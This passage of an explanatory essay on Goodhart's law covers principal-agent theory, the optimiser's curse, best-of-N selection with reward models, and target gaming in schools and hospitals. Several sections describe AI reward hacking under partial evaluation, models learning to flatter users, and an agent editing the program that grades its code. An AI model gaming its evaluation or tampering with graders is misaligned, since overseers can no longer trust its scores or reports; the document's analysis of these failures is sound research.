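Economists worked out much of this argument as it applies to employees in the early 1990s. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used the example of the American controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills on the tests. The opponents thought a fixed salary would be better.

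In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. The result depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the worker, for example because both draw on the same hours, and *complements* if effort on one makes the other easier.

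Suppose that a school can measure the teaching of basic skills but not of higher-order thinking. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

(B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + risk term).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces d units of effort on higher-order thinking. The risk term grows with random error in the measure and with the teacher's dislike of an uncertain income, and is zero for a teacher who does not mind risk.

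Suppose that, for such a teacher, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2. If each unit of effort on basic skills displaces a quarter of a unit on higher-order thinking, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what basic skills are worth. If it displaces half a unit, the best bonus is zero. If it displaces more than that, the school would do best to penalise good test scores. But if the tasks are complements, and each unit of effort on basic skills adds a quarter of a unit on higher-order thinking, the best bonus is 1.5, more than basic skills are worth by themselves. The best bonus for the same test can therefore be large in one school and zero in another, depending on how effort on basic skills changes effort on higher-order thinking, which the test does not measure.

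Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus is a mistake. A homeowner wants a building contractor to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to take care over the work, which is not. The contractor enjoys working up to a point and finds an hour of either task equally tiring, so for a fixed fee the contractor will work a certain number of hours and divide them however the homeowner asks. Even a small bonus for finishing on time changes this, because each hour of care then means giving up some of the bonus and gains the contractor nothing. The contractor stops taking care, which makes the job worthless.

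This is an actual loss, because the comparison is with a contract that has no bonus. It occurs even if the homeowner measures timeliness perfectly. But it depends on the hours being completely interchangeable and on the contractor having no preference between the tasks. A contractor who took some pride in careful work would presumably cut back on care only a little if the bonus were small.

Field experiments have found this kind of trade-off, with some exceptions. In one, at a large network of private schools in Pakistan, some teachers could earn raises through their pupils' test scores and others through their managers' assessments. According to the research network J-PAL, the two schemes raised test scores equally, but the test-score scheme harmed pupils' social and emotional development. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, report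 that the quality of teaching fell under the test-score scheme. They attribute most of the differences between the schemes to the noise and distortion in the two kinds of contract. A manager who visits a classroom can take account of things that are not on the test, which may be why the managers' scheme did better.

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) studied bonuses for the quantity produced by workers in Chinese factories. Inspectors hired for the study checked quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. Workers on piece rates already earned more by producing more, so they may have had less quality left to give up.

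### AI agents under partial evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI. In the model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity. More effort on a dimension improves it, with diminishing returns. The developers care about all of the dimensions, but the evaluation covers only some of them.

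The agent behaves as though it gave each dimension an *effective weight*:

- for a dimension that the evaluation covers, λ × evaluation weight + (1 − λ) × true weight;
- for a dimension that it does not cover, (1 − λ) × true weight.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The rest of the behaviour follows the developers' true weights, which the agent learned in training. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

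Suppose there are two dimensions with true weights of 1, the evaluation covers only the first and gives it a weight of 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. With square roots, the best division of effort is in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the agent divides one unit of effort 0.8 to 0.2. Other values of λ give other divisions:

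| λ | Effort on the evaluated dimension | Effort on the other dimension | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

Wang and Huang prove that the total is below the ideal whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation misses something, and they conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". But in the worked case with λ at 0.5, the shortfall is only about 5%. The theorem also establishes a loss only relative to the ideal. An agent that did nothing would produce a total of zero, so every agent in the table is much better than no agent.

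Wang and Huang then define a *distortion index* for each dimension as its effective weight divided by its true weight. In the worked case, the index is 1 for the evaluated dimension and 0.5 for the other. They propose calculating it before releasing a model, by examining how the reward model's score responds to each dimension and asking experts or users how much each one matters. For example, if human raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward model will overweight users' satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the index will predict that the model flatters users.

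They misread the index when they say that an agent puts too little effort into an evaluated dimension whose index is below 1. If we lower the evaluation weight in the worked case from 1 to 0.9, the first dimension has an index of 0.95 and still receives 0.78 of the effort, far more than the ideal 0.5. Because the budget is fixed, whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. The calculation also requires the true weights and a list of what the evaluation misses, and developers who had both could build a better evaluation.

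Wang and Huang's other main claim concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent may use one tool's output wrongly in another. If every pair matters, 10 tools bring 55 dimensions and 100 tools bring 5,050. Developers who evaluate three dimensions per tool would cover 55% of them with 10 tools and 6% with 100. As tools are added, coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

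Developers could instead test the finished result, which depends on all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But the number of scores matters less than which features affect them. The goal in their model is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would neglect nothing. Testing whether a program works will catch many errors in how the agent combined its tools, though it may not show whether anyone else could maintain the code.

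Their model does not support their further conclusion that hacking becomes more severe without bound as coverage shrinks. With many equally valuable dimensions and everything else as in the worked case, the agent loses 5.1% of the attainable value if the evaluation covers half of the dimensions, 5.7% if it covers a third, and only 2.4% if it covers 6%. The loss shrinks because an agent that faces almost no evaluation falls back on the weights it has absorbed, which are assumed to be right in the model. If λ were 1, the agent would have nothing to fall back on and would lose about three quarters of the attainable value at 6% coverage. The danger of adding tools therefore depends heavily on how the agent behaves on dimensions the evaluation omits.

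### Every feature, with the wrong weights

Including every feature in the proxy solves the problem only if the weights are about right. Suppose a household has a fixed budget to divide among several goods, and its well-being is

p₁ ln f₁ + p₂ ln f₂ + …,

where f₁ is the share of the budget that goes to the first good, p₁ is that good's true weight, and the weights add up to 1. The logarithm means that doubling the spending on a good always adds the same amount. The last pound spent on each good should add equally to well-being, which happens when each good's share of the budget equals its weight.

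If an assistant does the shopping with mistaken weights q₁, q₂ and so on, it will spend those shares instead. The household then loses

p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …,

which is the KL divergence again, this time between the true weights and the mistaken ones.

Suppose food and medicine matter equally. If the assistant gives medicine a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the loss is 0.22. At a weight of 0.01 it is 1.61, and at one in a million it is 6.21. The loss has no upper limit as the weight approaches zero, although each tenfold cut adds only about 1.15. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If medicine were worthless and the assistant spent half the budget on it, the household would lose 0.69. This is a reason to give at least some weight to things that might matter.

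The loss is unlimited because, under a logarithm, having none of a good is infinitely bad. With square roots, as in the AI example, ignoring one of two equally important dimensions reduces the total only from 1.414 to 1. Logarithms are more suitable for goods like food and medicine than for features like the layout of a report.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result about proxies that include every feature and increase with each of them, but trade them off in the wrong way. Maximising such a proxy always leads to a state on the *frontier*, where no feature can rise unless another falls. But for any state on the frontier, however bad, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant using a proxy that increases with both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction,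 yet it could still end up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all.

In Neth's example, the worst points on the frontier are its two ends, each with a total of 4.25. A proxy that gave beauty one-nineteenth the weight of happiness would lead to the same state as one that left beauty out. No proxy that increases with both features could lead to a worse state. Cross and colleagues show only that bad proxies of this kind exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

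### When omitted features survive

The proof about omitted features depends on lowering one of them to free part of the budget, but some features use none of it. A nurse who calls patients by name sees as many in a day as one who does not, so a hospital that maximises the number of patients seen gains nothing by ending this habit. The habit could still disappear by accident, since the measure does not include it, but optimising the measure would not remove it.

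Other omitted features help to produce the measured one. Suppose a school that maximises test scores has 20 hours a week to divide between drill and discussion. Pupils who have talked about a text read it better, so the first four hours of discussion raise scores more than the same hours of drill would. After that, drill raises them more. The school will therefore keep four hours of discussion, even though it doesn't measure discussion. If eight hours would be best for the pupils, the school still falls short of the ideal, but it keeps discussion well above the minimum. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured dimension can also benefit unmeasured ones, and argue that this reduces the distortion without removing it.

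*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg, 2018) studies how an evaluator can get people to improve themselves instead of gaming the evaluation, when both would raise their scores. The main result is that if any reasonable scoring rule can produce the intended effort, a weighted sum of the measured features can too. So if no weighted sum makes studying a better use of a pupil's time than learning tricks for the test, a more complicated formula using the same features won't either, and the school needs to measure something else.

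## Why selecting the highest scores selects the measure's errors

A proxy can mislead even someone who changes nothing and only picks the highest-scoring option from a list. The top options tend to be ones the measure overrates, even if the measure is right on average.

Suppose a research council scores grant proposals and funds the one with the highest score. Each score is

measure = goal + discrepancy,

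where the goal is the proposal's true quality and the discrepancy is the error in its score. Overrated proposals have positive errors and underrated ones have negative errors. The measure is *unbiased* if the errors average zero at every level of quality. A proposal can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, and most winners are a bit of both, so the average error among winners is above zero.

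### The optimiser's curse

Auction theorists call one form of this the *winner's curse*. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of an item worth $10 to every bidder. Each bids an estimate that is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. The estimates are right on average, but the highest bidder has probably overestimated.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens whenever someone compares estimates and picks the option with the highest one. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average shortfall is about 2.0.

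The curse is weaker when one option really is better, because that option can be chosen without a lucky error. If each of the three options is worth 1 more than the next, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave the expected disappointment as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

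If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best bet, even though its estimate is too high. The danger is greater when some estimates are less reliable than others. In another of Arbital's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the bad actions is about $96 on average, so someone who follows the highest estimate overall picks a bad action about 90% of the time. They lose about $17 on average, while picking at random would lose only $5.

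Smith and Winkler correct for this by moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moving unreliable estimates further. Suppose experience suggests that actions of this kind are worth −$5 on average, with a standard deviation of $15. The estimate of $96 then shrinks to about −$3, while a reliable estimate of $12 stays at about $12, so the good action ranks first. But the decision-maker has to know how unreliable each estimate is. Arbital warns that if these adjustments are badly wrong for some options, a search over enough options will tend to find them.

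The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the same problem in a proxy objective *Goodhart's curse*. An optimiser that searches for high proxy values tends to end up where the proxy exceeds the goal, even though it is not looking for errors. Smith and Winkler's decision-makers later learn what their choice was worth, but people who rely on a proxy because they cannot measure the goal may never learn this.

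### When a wider search still helps

Suppose the quality of the council's proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the proposal's quality plus an error, and the errors follow the same curve but are independent of quality. The highest-scoring of 1,000 proposals will score about 4.6. Since quality and error vary equally, each contributes about 2.3 to that score on average.

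The truly best proposal in the pool has a quality of about 3.2, so the council's choice falls short by about 0.9. But a proposal picked at random has an average quality of 0, so even this poor measure helps a great deal. A wider search helps further, since the best-scoring of a million proposals has an expected quality of about 3.4.

Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with observing that if the measure and the goal follow a joint normal distribution and are positively correlated, choosing the highest score is the best way to get a high value of the goal. Selection is therefore not harmful merely because the winner's score overstates its value.

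### One large error in a thousand

Now suppose the council scores 999 proposals in 1,000 perfectly. The other one, whatever its quality, gets a score that is too high by a random amount, always far larger than any real difference in quality. This might happen if a clerk sometimes types extra digits.

If the pool contains no large error, the best proposal wins. Otherwise, the proposal with the largest error wins, and its expected quality is 0, the same as a random proposal's. The winner's expected quality is therefore the chance that the pool contains no large error, multiplied by the expected quality of the best proposal.

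| Proposals | Chance of no large error | Quality of the best proposal | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.85 | 0.0002 |

With 10 proposals, large errors hardly matter, and the council is limited mainly by having so few to choose from. With 100, the improvement in the best proposal easily outweighs the 10% chance of a large error. With 1,000, the best proposal is better still, but there is a 63% chance that a wrongly scored one beats it. With 10,000, about ten proposals have large errors, and one of them almost certainly wins. The last figure is so low only because the errors differ in size. If they were all equal, the winner would be the best of those ten proposals, with a quality of about 1.5.

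Expected quality peaks at about 130 proposals, then falls with each additional proposal. In a pool of 100, this measure gives an expected quality of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the measure with bell-curve errors. In a pool of 1,000, it gives 1.2, compared with 2.3. A council that compared the two measures on a small pool would therefore choose the worse one for a large pool.

The same arithmetic applies to *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the expected quality of the chosen answer by at most

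(1 − (1 − δ)^N) × the range of possible quality.

For a defect in the top thousandth, the limit is 1% of the range with 10 answers, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The defect is very hard to detect until N approaches 1/δ, so a test on a small pool cannot show that a larger one is safe.

### Why the shape of the error matters

Errors less extreme than the clerk's can also cause trouble. Suppose half of all proposals are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. A proposal that scores 10 is either a good one with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The score is strong evidence that the proposal is good only if an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9.

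The table shows the chance that a proposal with a given score is good, under three distributions of error. The first is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The second is an exponential distribution, in which errors become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit of size. The third is a power law, in which errors become 16 times rarer each time their size doubles.

| Score | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
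|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Under the bell curve, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is very strong evidence of quality. Under the power law, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9, and an error of 100 is only slightly rarer than an error of 99, so an extremely high score is almost no evidence of quality. The power law has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

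Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this for goals with a highest and a lowest possible value and errors that are independent of the goal. As N grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the maximum if the errors follow a bell curve, levels off below the maximum if their tail is exponential, and falls back to the pool's average if their tail is heavy.

### The weak and strong laws

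The last two of these cases match El-Mhamdi and Hoang's distinction between a weak and a strong Goodhart's law. They examine the correlation between the measure and the goal among only the top-scoring options. With exponential errors and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, this correlation is exactly zero once selection is narrow enough, so selecting more narrowly is useless (the weak law). With power-law errors, the correlation becomes negative, so selecting more narrowly lowers the expected quality (the strong law).

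The correlation becomes negative because proposals that need a larger power-law error to pass the threshold tend to exceed it by more. With the power law in the table, an error known to be at least x averages 1.5x. If the council considers only proposals that score at least 10, proposals of quality 0 need an error of at least 10, so those that pass score 15 on average. Proposals of quality 1 need an error of at least 9, which averages 13.5, so those that pass score 14.5 on average. The worse proposals that pass therefore tend to score higher.

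The harm is limited as long as errors are independent of quality. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, expected quality rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls back to the average of the pool. Extreme selection therefore loses the gains of moderate selection but does no worse than picking at random.

They offer a rule of thumb for where to stop. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal across all the options, it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than

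√(1/ρ² − 1).

By their figures, the smallest group that can be selected safely is the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9, and the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule was derived for an evenly spread goal with independent power-law errors, and it fails in several other cases. If the goal and the errors both follow bell curves, the expected quality keeps rising however narrow the selection. If quality has a heavier tail than the errors, as it might among start-up companies, the correlation at the top approaches 1, because the highest scores mostly belong to options of exceptional quality. If both have power-law tails but the errors' tail is heavier, selection may have to be very narrow before it does harm. In an example where the errors' standard deviation was 1/256 of the goal's, following the rule would mean stopping at one option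 in 256, but the correlation became negative only at around one in 4 million.

The rule's constants are also too strict for the case it was built on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the variance of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 to be 1, when it is 1/12. As a result, they multiply the size of the errors by √12 when they should divide by it. In the exponential case, their formula implies that further selection becomes useless at the top 75% for a correlation of 0.9 and at the top 43% for 0.99. The corrected figures are about 14% and 4%, and selecting usefully down to the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.9994. The average quality at the corrected 14% is already 0.86 out of 1, so further selection becomes useless only after most of the possible gain in quality has been achieved. The same mistake affects the power-law case, where the best fraction to select is roughly 3.5 times smaller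 than the rule suggests if the errors are small. Narrow selection still needs a very accurate measure, but the published percentages are too strict to use as cut-offs.

### When errors depend on quality

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case where the error depends on the goal, using a recommendation algorithm with one adjustable setting. They calculated the measure as if users' tastes were ten times as resistant to influence from past recommendations as they really were. Across 100,000 random settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. But the setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539.

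Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They also classify outcomes by what happens to the goal as the score threshold rises:

- under the *benign* law, the correlation at the top fades to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum;
- under the *weak* law, the goal stays below its maximum;
- under the *strong* law, the goal falls to its minimum.

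The heavy-tailed case that returns to the average of the pool is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by this one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first show that if the goal and the error follow a joint bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error, Goodhart's law is benign whatever the correlation between them. The correlation changes only how fast the goal rises with the score. They also find that the goal is higher at a given score if good options tend to be underrated. But underrating good options also bunches the scores together, so fewer options reach that score. A council that funds a fixed share of proposals will therefore usually do worse with such errors than with independent ones, unless the link between error and quality is very strong.

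Bell-curve errors can still cause failure if they vary more for some options than for others. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a reward model that gives right answers a higher average score than wrong ones, but whose scores for wrong answers are more spread out. With few answers to choose from, the higher average helps right answers win. With many, the highest score probably belongs to a wrong answer. The two sides draw level at roughly

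N = exp( (difference in average scores)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 3,000 answers. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 lowers the crossover to about 7.

An unbiased measure can fail in a similar way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality follows a standard bell curve and the measure is exact except for options with a quality between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. A score of 4 is about 150 times as likely to come from one of these middling options as from an option with a quality of 4. As the selection threshold rises, the expected quality of the selected options tends to 1, so selection still ends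 with middling options when far better ones exist. The limit is 1, rather than 0 as the paper states, because options at the top of the middling range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score.

Gui and colleagues show that when errors follow a bell curve, extreme selection leads to whatever level of quality has the most variable errors. If that level is below average, the outcome is worse than picking at random. In one of their simulated failures, the measure still ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse options. If there is no limit to how bad an option can be, the expected quality then falls without limit.

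Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case also links poor quality to large errors. Quality averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and the errors as a whole have a power-law tail. As the threshold rises, the expected quality falls to 0, which is the strong law in their sense. Surprisingly, they also find that it falls faster when the tail is lighter. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the expected quality is about 0.01 if the density of errors falls as 1/x³, and about 0.0001 if it falls as 1/x⁵.

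This comparison uses the same score threshold for both tails, and about 1% of options pass it with the heavier tail but only 0.01% with the lighter one. In this model, the expected quality of the selected options is approximately the fraction selected, so a council that funds the top 1% gets an expected quality of about 0.01 with either tail. The lighter tail is worse only for someone who fixes the threshold in advance. In both cases, the damage comes from the link between poor quality and large errors.

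### Whether real errors are well behaved

These failures may be rare if real errors are mostly modest and roughly bell-shaped. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this in AI, where the scores of two reward models were consistent with light tails. But tails are hard to estimate, and their shape is weaker evidence of how rare the failures will be than it might seem.

Extreme scores are rare, so an estimate of the tail rests on few observations. The Hill estimator, a common method, uses only the highest K scores in a sample. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), by Hsu, Lei and Chen, explains that a small K makes the estimate noisy, while a large K includes ordinary scores that provide little information about the tail.

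Zhou (2026) shows how easily estimates of tail shape can mislead in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, which uses automatic toxicity scores for text from four language models. The *tail index* is zero for a light tail and positive for a heavy one. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model appeared to raise its index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The raw scores also seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, but only because the scores were capped at 1. After Zhou rescaled them to remove this cap, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative. One pair of models still appeared to differ, but only at one of the five cut-offs Zhou tried.

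Zhou points out that the problem with limits doesn't affect Kwa and colleagues' measurements, because their reward scores had no upper limit. But Kwa and colleagues measured the reward, which is the sum of the goal and the error. Light-tailed rewards make heavy-tailed errors unlikely without ruling them out, and don't show whether the errors depend on quality. No sample rules out rare defects either. A sample of 30,000 scores has about a 74% chance of containing no example of a defect that affects one answer in 100,000.

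A more direct test is to check whether the highest-scoring answers are good. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using 32 answers to each question, each already known to be correct or incorrect. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in coding. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, choosing between two answers gave the best result, and choosing among 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 6 percentage points. With three others, using the scores at all was worse than picking at random. For one of these, InternLM2-7B, choosing among 32 answers lowered the share of correct programs by 17 points.

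The spread of the top scores predicted these failures worse than guessing did. The reward models' ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of answers predicted them almost as well as the direct check did. For most of these reward models and tasks, then, the reply is right, at least when choosing among 32 answers. The results don't show whether this holds for a search through thousands.

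## How acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal

Acting on a measure can break its correlation with the goal, even if that correlation was real when someone checked it. A research council that only picks from finished proposals doesn't change them, so its measure can mislead it only where scores and merit already differed. But most people who pursue a number also push quantities to untried levels or change the process that produces the number, and other people adjust their behaviour once they see what earns a high score.

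Manheim and Garrabrant sort measure failures into four types. *Regressional* failure is the selection effect, in which selecting for high scores also selects for errors. *Extremal* failure happens when the search reaches states unlike any in which someone has checked the measure. *Causal* failure happens when someone changes an indicator that does not produce the goal. *Adversarial* failure happens when people with their own aims adapt to the measure. They treat tampering, where someone alters the number directly, as a kind of causal failure, but tampering leaves different traces from other causal failures and needs a different remedy.

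### Levels that nobody has tried

Suppose the true gain in a field's yield from x bags of fertiliser is 10x − 0.1x³ kilograms. A farmer who has tried only one or two bags concludes that each bag adds 10 kilograms, which is wrong by about 4% at most for those amounts. She then uses this rule to decide how much to buy.

| Bags | Predicted gain (kg) | True gain (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 19.2 |
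| 4 | 40 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 60 | 38.4 |
| 8 | 80 | 28.8 |
| 12 | 120 | −52.8 |

The same curve relates fertiliser to yield throughout, but the effect of its cubed term is too small to notice at two bags and ruins the crop at twelve. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. They count extremal failure as a failure of selection because it can happen without anyone changing how fertiliser works. A buyer who picked farms by how much fertiliser they already used would make the same mistake.

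In the other kind of extremal failure, a *change in regime*, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes beyond some boundary. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed accurately up to its design limit but read too low above it. Similarly, wind speed increases with height in a regular way only up to the top of the atmosphere's lowest layer.

The farmer could discover her mistake by increasing the dose in steps and weighing the crop each time. She would expect going from four bags to six to add 20 kilograms, but it would add only 4.8. A change in regime may give no such sign before the boundary is reached. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than the selection effect because an optimiser's behaviour can change sharply "with little or no warning".

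### Moving the indicator without the goal

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, of whom 20 have an infection, and 18 of the infected patients and 2 of the others have a fever. Only 2 of the 80 patients with a normal temperature are infected, so a doctor who sends all 80 home is right 97.5% of the time.

Now suppose the hospital sets a target for normal temperatures and gives every patient a drug that reduces fever. All 100 patients now have a normal temperature, but 20 still have an infection. The chance that a patient with a normal temperature has an infection has risen from 2.5% to 20%. The thermometer is as accurate as before, but temperature no longer indicates infection because the drug reduces the fever without treating the infection that causes it.

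Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case in which the measure and the goal share a cause. Two school tests may correlate because both reward general skill at taking tests. If a teacher trains every pupil in that skill, scores on both tests may rise and the pupils may be better off. But the remaining differences between pupils come from other things, so a pupil's score on one test becomes a less reliable guide to their score on the other.

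Acting on a correlation can break it, even for someone who understands the causes perfectly. For example, a company may use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, but if it builds enough of them in one area, they slow the wind and the model's predictions no longer hold there.

The hospital can't detect a causal failure from records of untreated patients, however many records it has. It would have to give the drug to some patients at random and then test everyone for infection.

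### People who know the measure

Adversarial failure can occur even if nobody falsifies anything. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model, the regulator's measure is its goal plus an irrelevant quantity X, and another party arranges for X to coincide with its own goal.

Suppose a city council scores building plans on their quality, but polished drawings also raise the score. Half of a developer's plans are profitable for the developer and half are unprofitable, and half of each group have polished drawings. The developer submits only the polished profitable plans and the plain unprofitable ones. Half of the submitted plans are unprofitable, so the list looks balanced. But the council favours plans with high scores, so it favours the polished ones, which are all profitable for the developer.

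Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *cobra effect* for cases where the regulator ties a reward to the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the classification, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and raises the concern that it refers to agents while the other categories are statistical. The categories do overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that an adversary works by causing one of the other failures. But the presence of an adversary matters because the developer will respond to a correction by looking for whatever else raises the score, whereas fertiliser does not respond when a farmer corrects her formula.

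In a well-measured case, people in English hospitals gamed a target that also did a lot of good. From 2004 the government required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the share to 95% in late 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Managers could also lose their jobs if their hospital missed the target.

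*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) covers 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The researchers found a large spike in departures just before the four-hour target. They had no ordinary comparison group, because no hospital was exempt and no systematic records existed from before the target. They estimated what the distribution of waits would have looked like without the spike by fitting a curve to waits well below and well above four hours.

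The waiting-time target cut waits by an estimated 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients. The additional admissions involved no significant extra treatment in hospital, which suggests that many were made only to end the recorded wait, and the government's payments for inpatients rose by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. The IFS, a British economic research institute, estimated that this meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life similar to that of treatments the health service routinely funds.

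Shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to have saved these lives. The target's effects on waits and deaths both varied with how ill patients were, but its effect on admissions did not. Crowding on the wards affected admissions but hardly affected waits, and the fall in deaths did not vary with it. The target therefore improved outcomes despite a good deal of gaming, because waiting is itself dangerous for some patients.

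The two main assumptions behind the estimates are that hospitals did not take staff away from patients far from the four-hour mark, and that the patients whose waits they cut to below four hours resembled those whose waits they did not. Gruber and colleagues found support for both, but neither is certain. They also checked whether staff had entered false times. Without false entries, the last digit of the recorded minutes should be evenly spread from 0 to 9, and departures from this pattern suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. This test might miss careful falsification, but false times would not explain why deaths fell.

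Ambulance services in the UK show how much pressure to meet a target can matter. All four countries adopted a target for ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England published ratings that shamed services for missing the target, and only England met it, while the others missed it by large margins. However, these are reported response times, and the ratings gave English services a reason to report faster times as well as to drive faster.

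Bevan and Hamblin also describe New York's public reports on deaths after heart surgery, which began in 1989. By 1992 the state had the lowest death rate in the country, adjusted for how ill patients were. Other researchers found that compulsory reporting gives surgeons an incentive to turn away difficult patients. A hospital can improve its figures by operating better or by refusing the people most likely to die, and readers cannot tell from the published rate which it has done.

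### Changing the number itself

Tampering can raise a number without changing the thing it measures. A teacher can change wrong answers on pupils' answer sheets after an exam, and an AI agent can edit the program that grades its code. The number then reflects the tampering and is no longer evidence that the pupils learned or that the code works.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on annual reading and mathematics tests from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 700,000 pupil-years. They looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in a class's scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year, which would be expected if the pupils had not learned the material. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving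 the same answers to a run of hard questions, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

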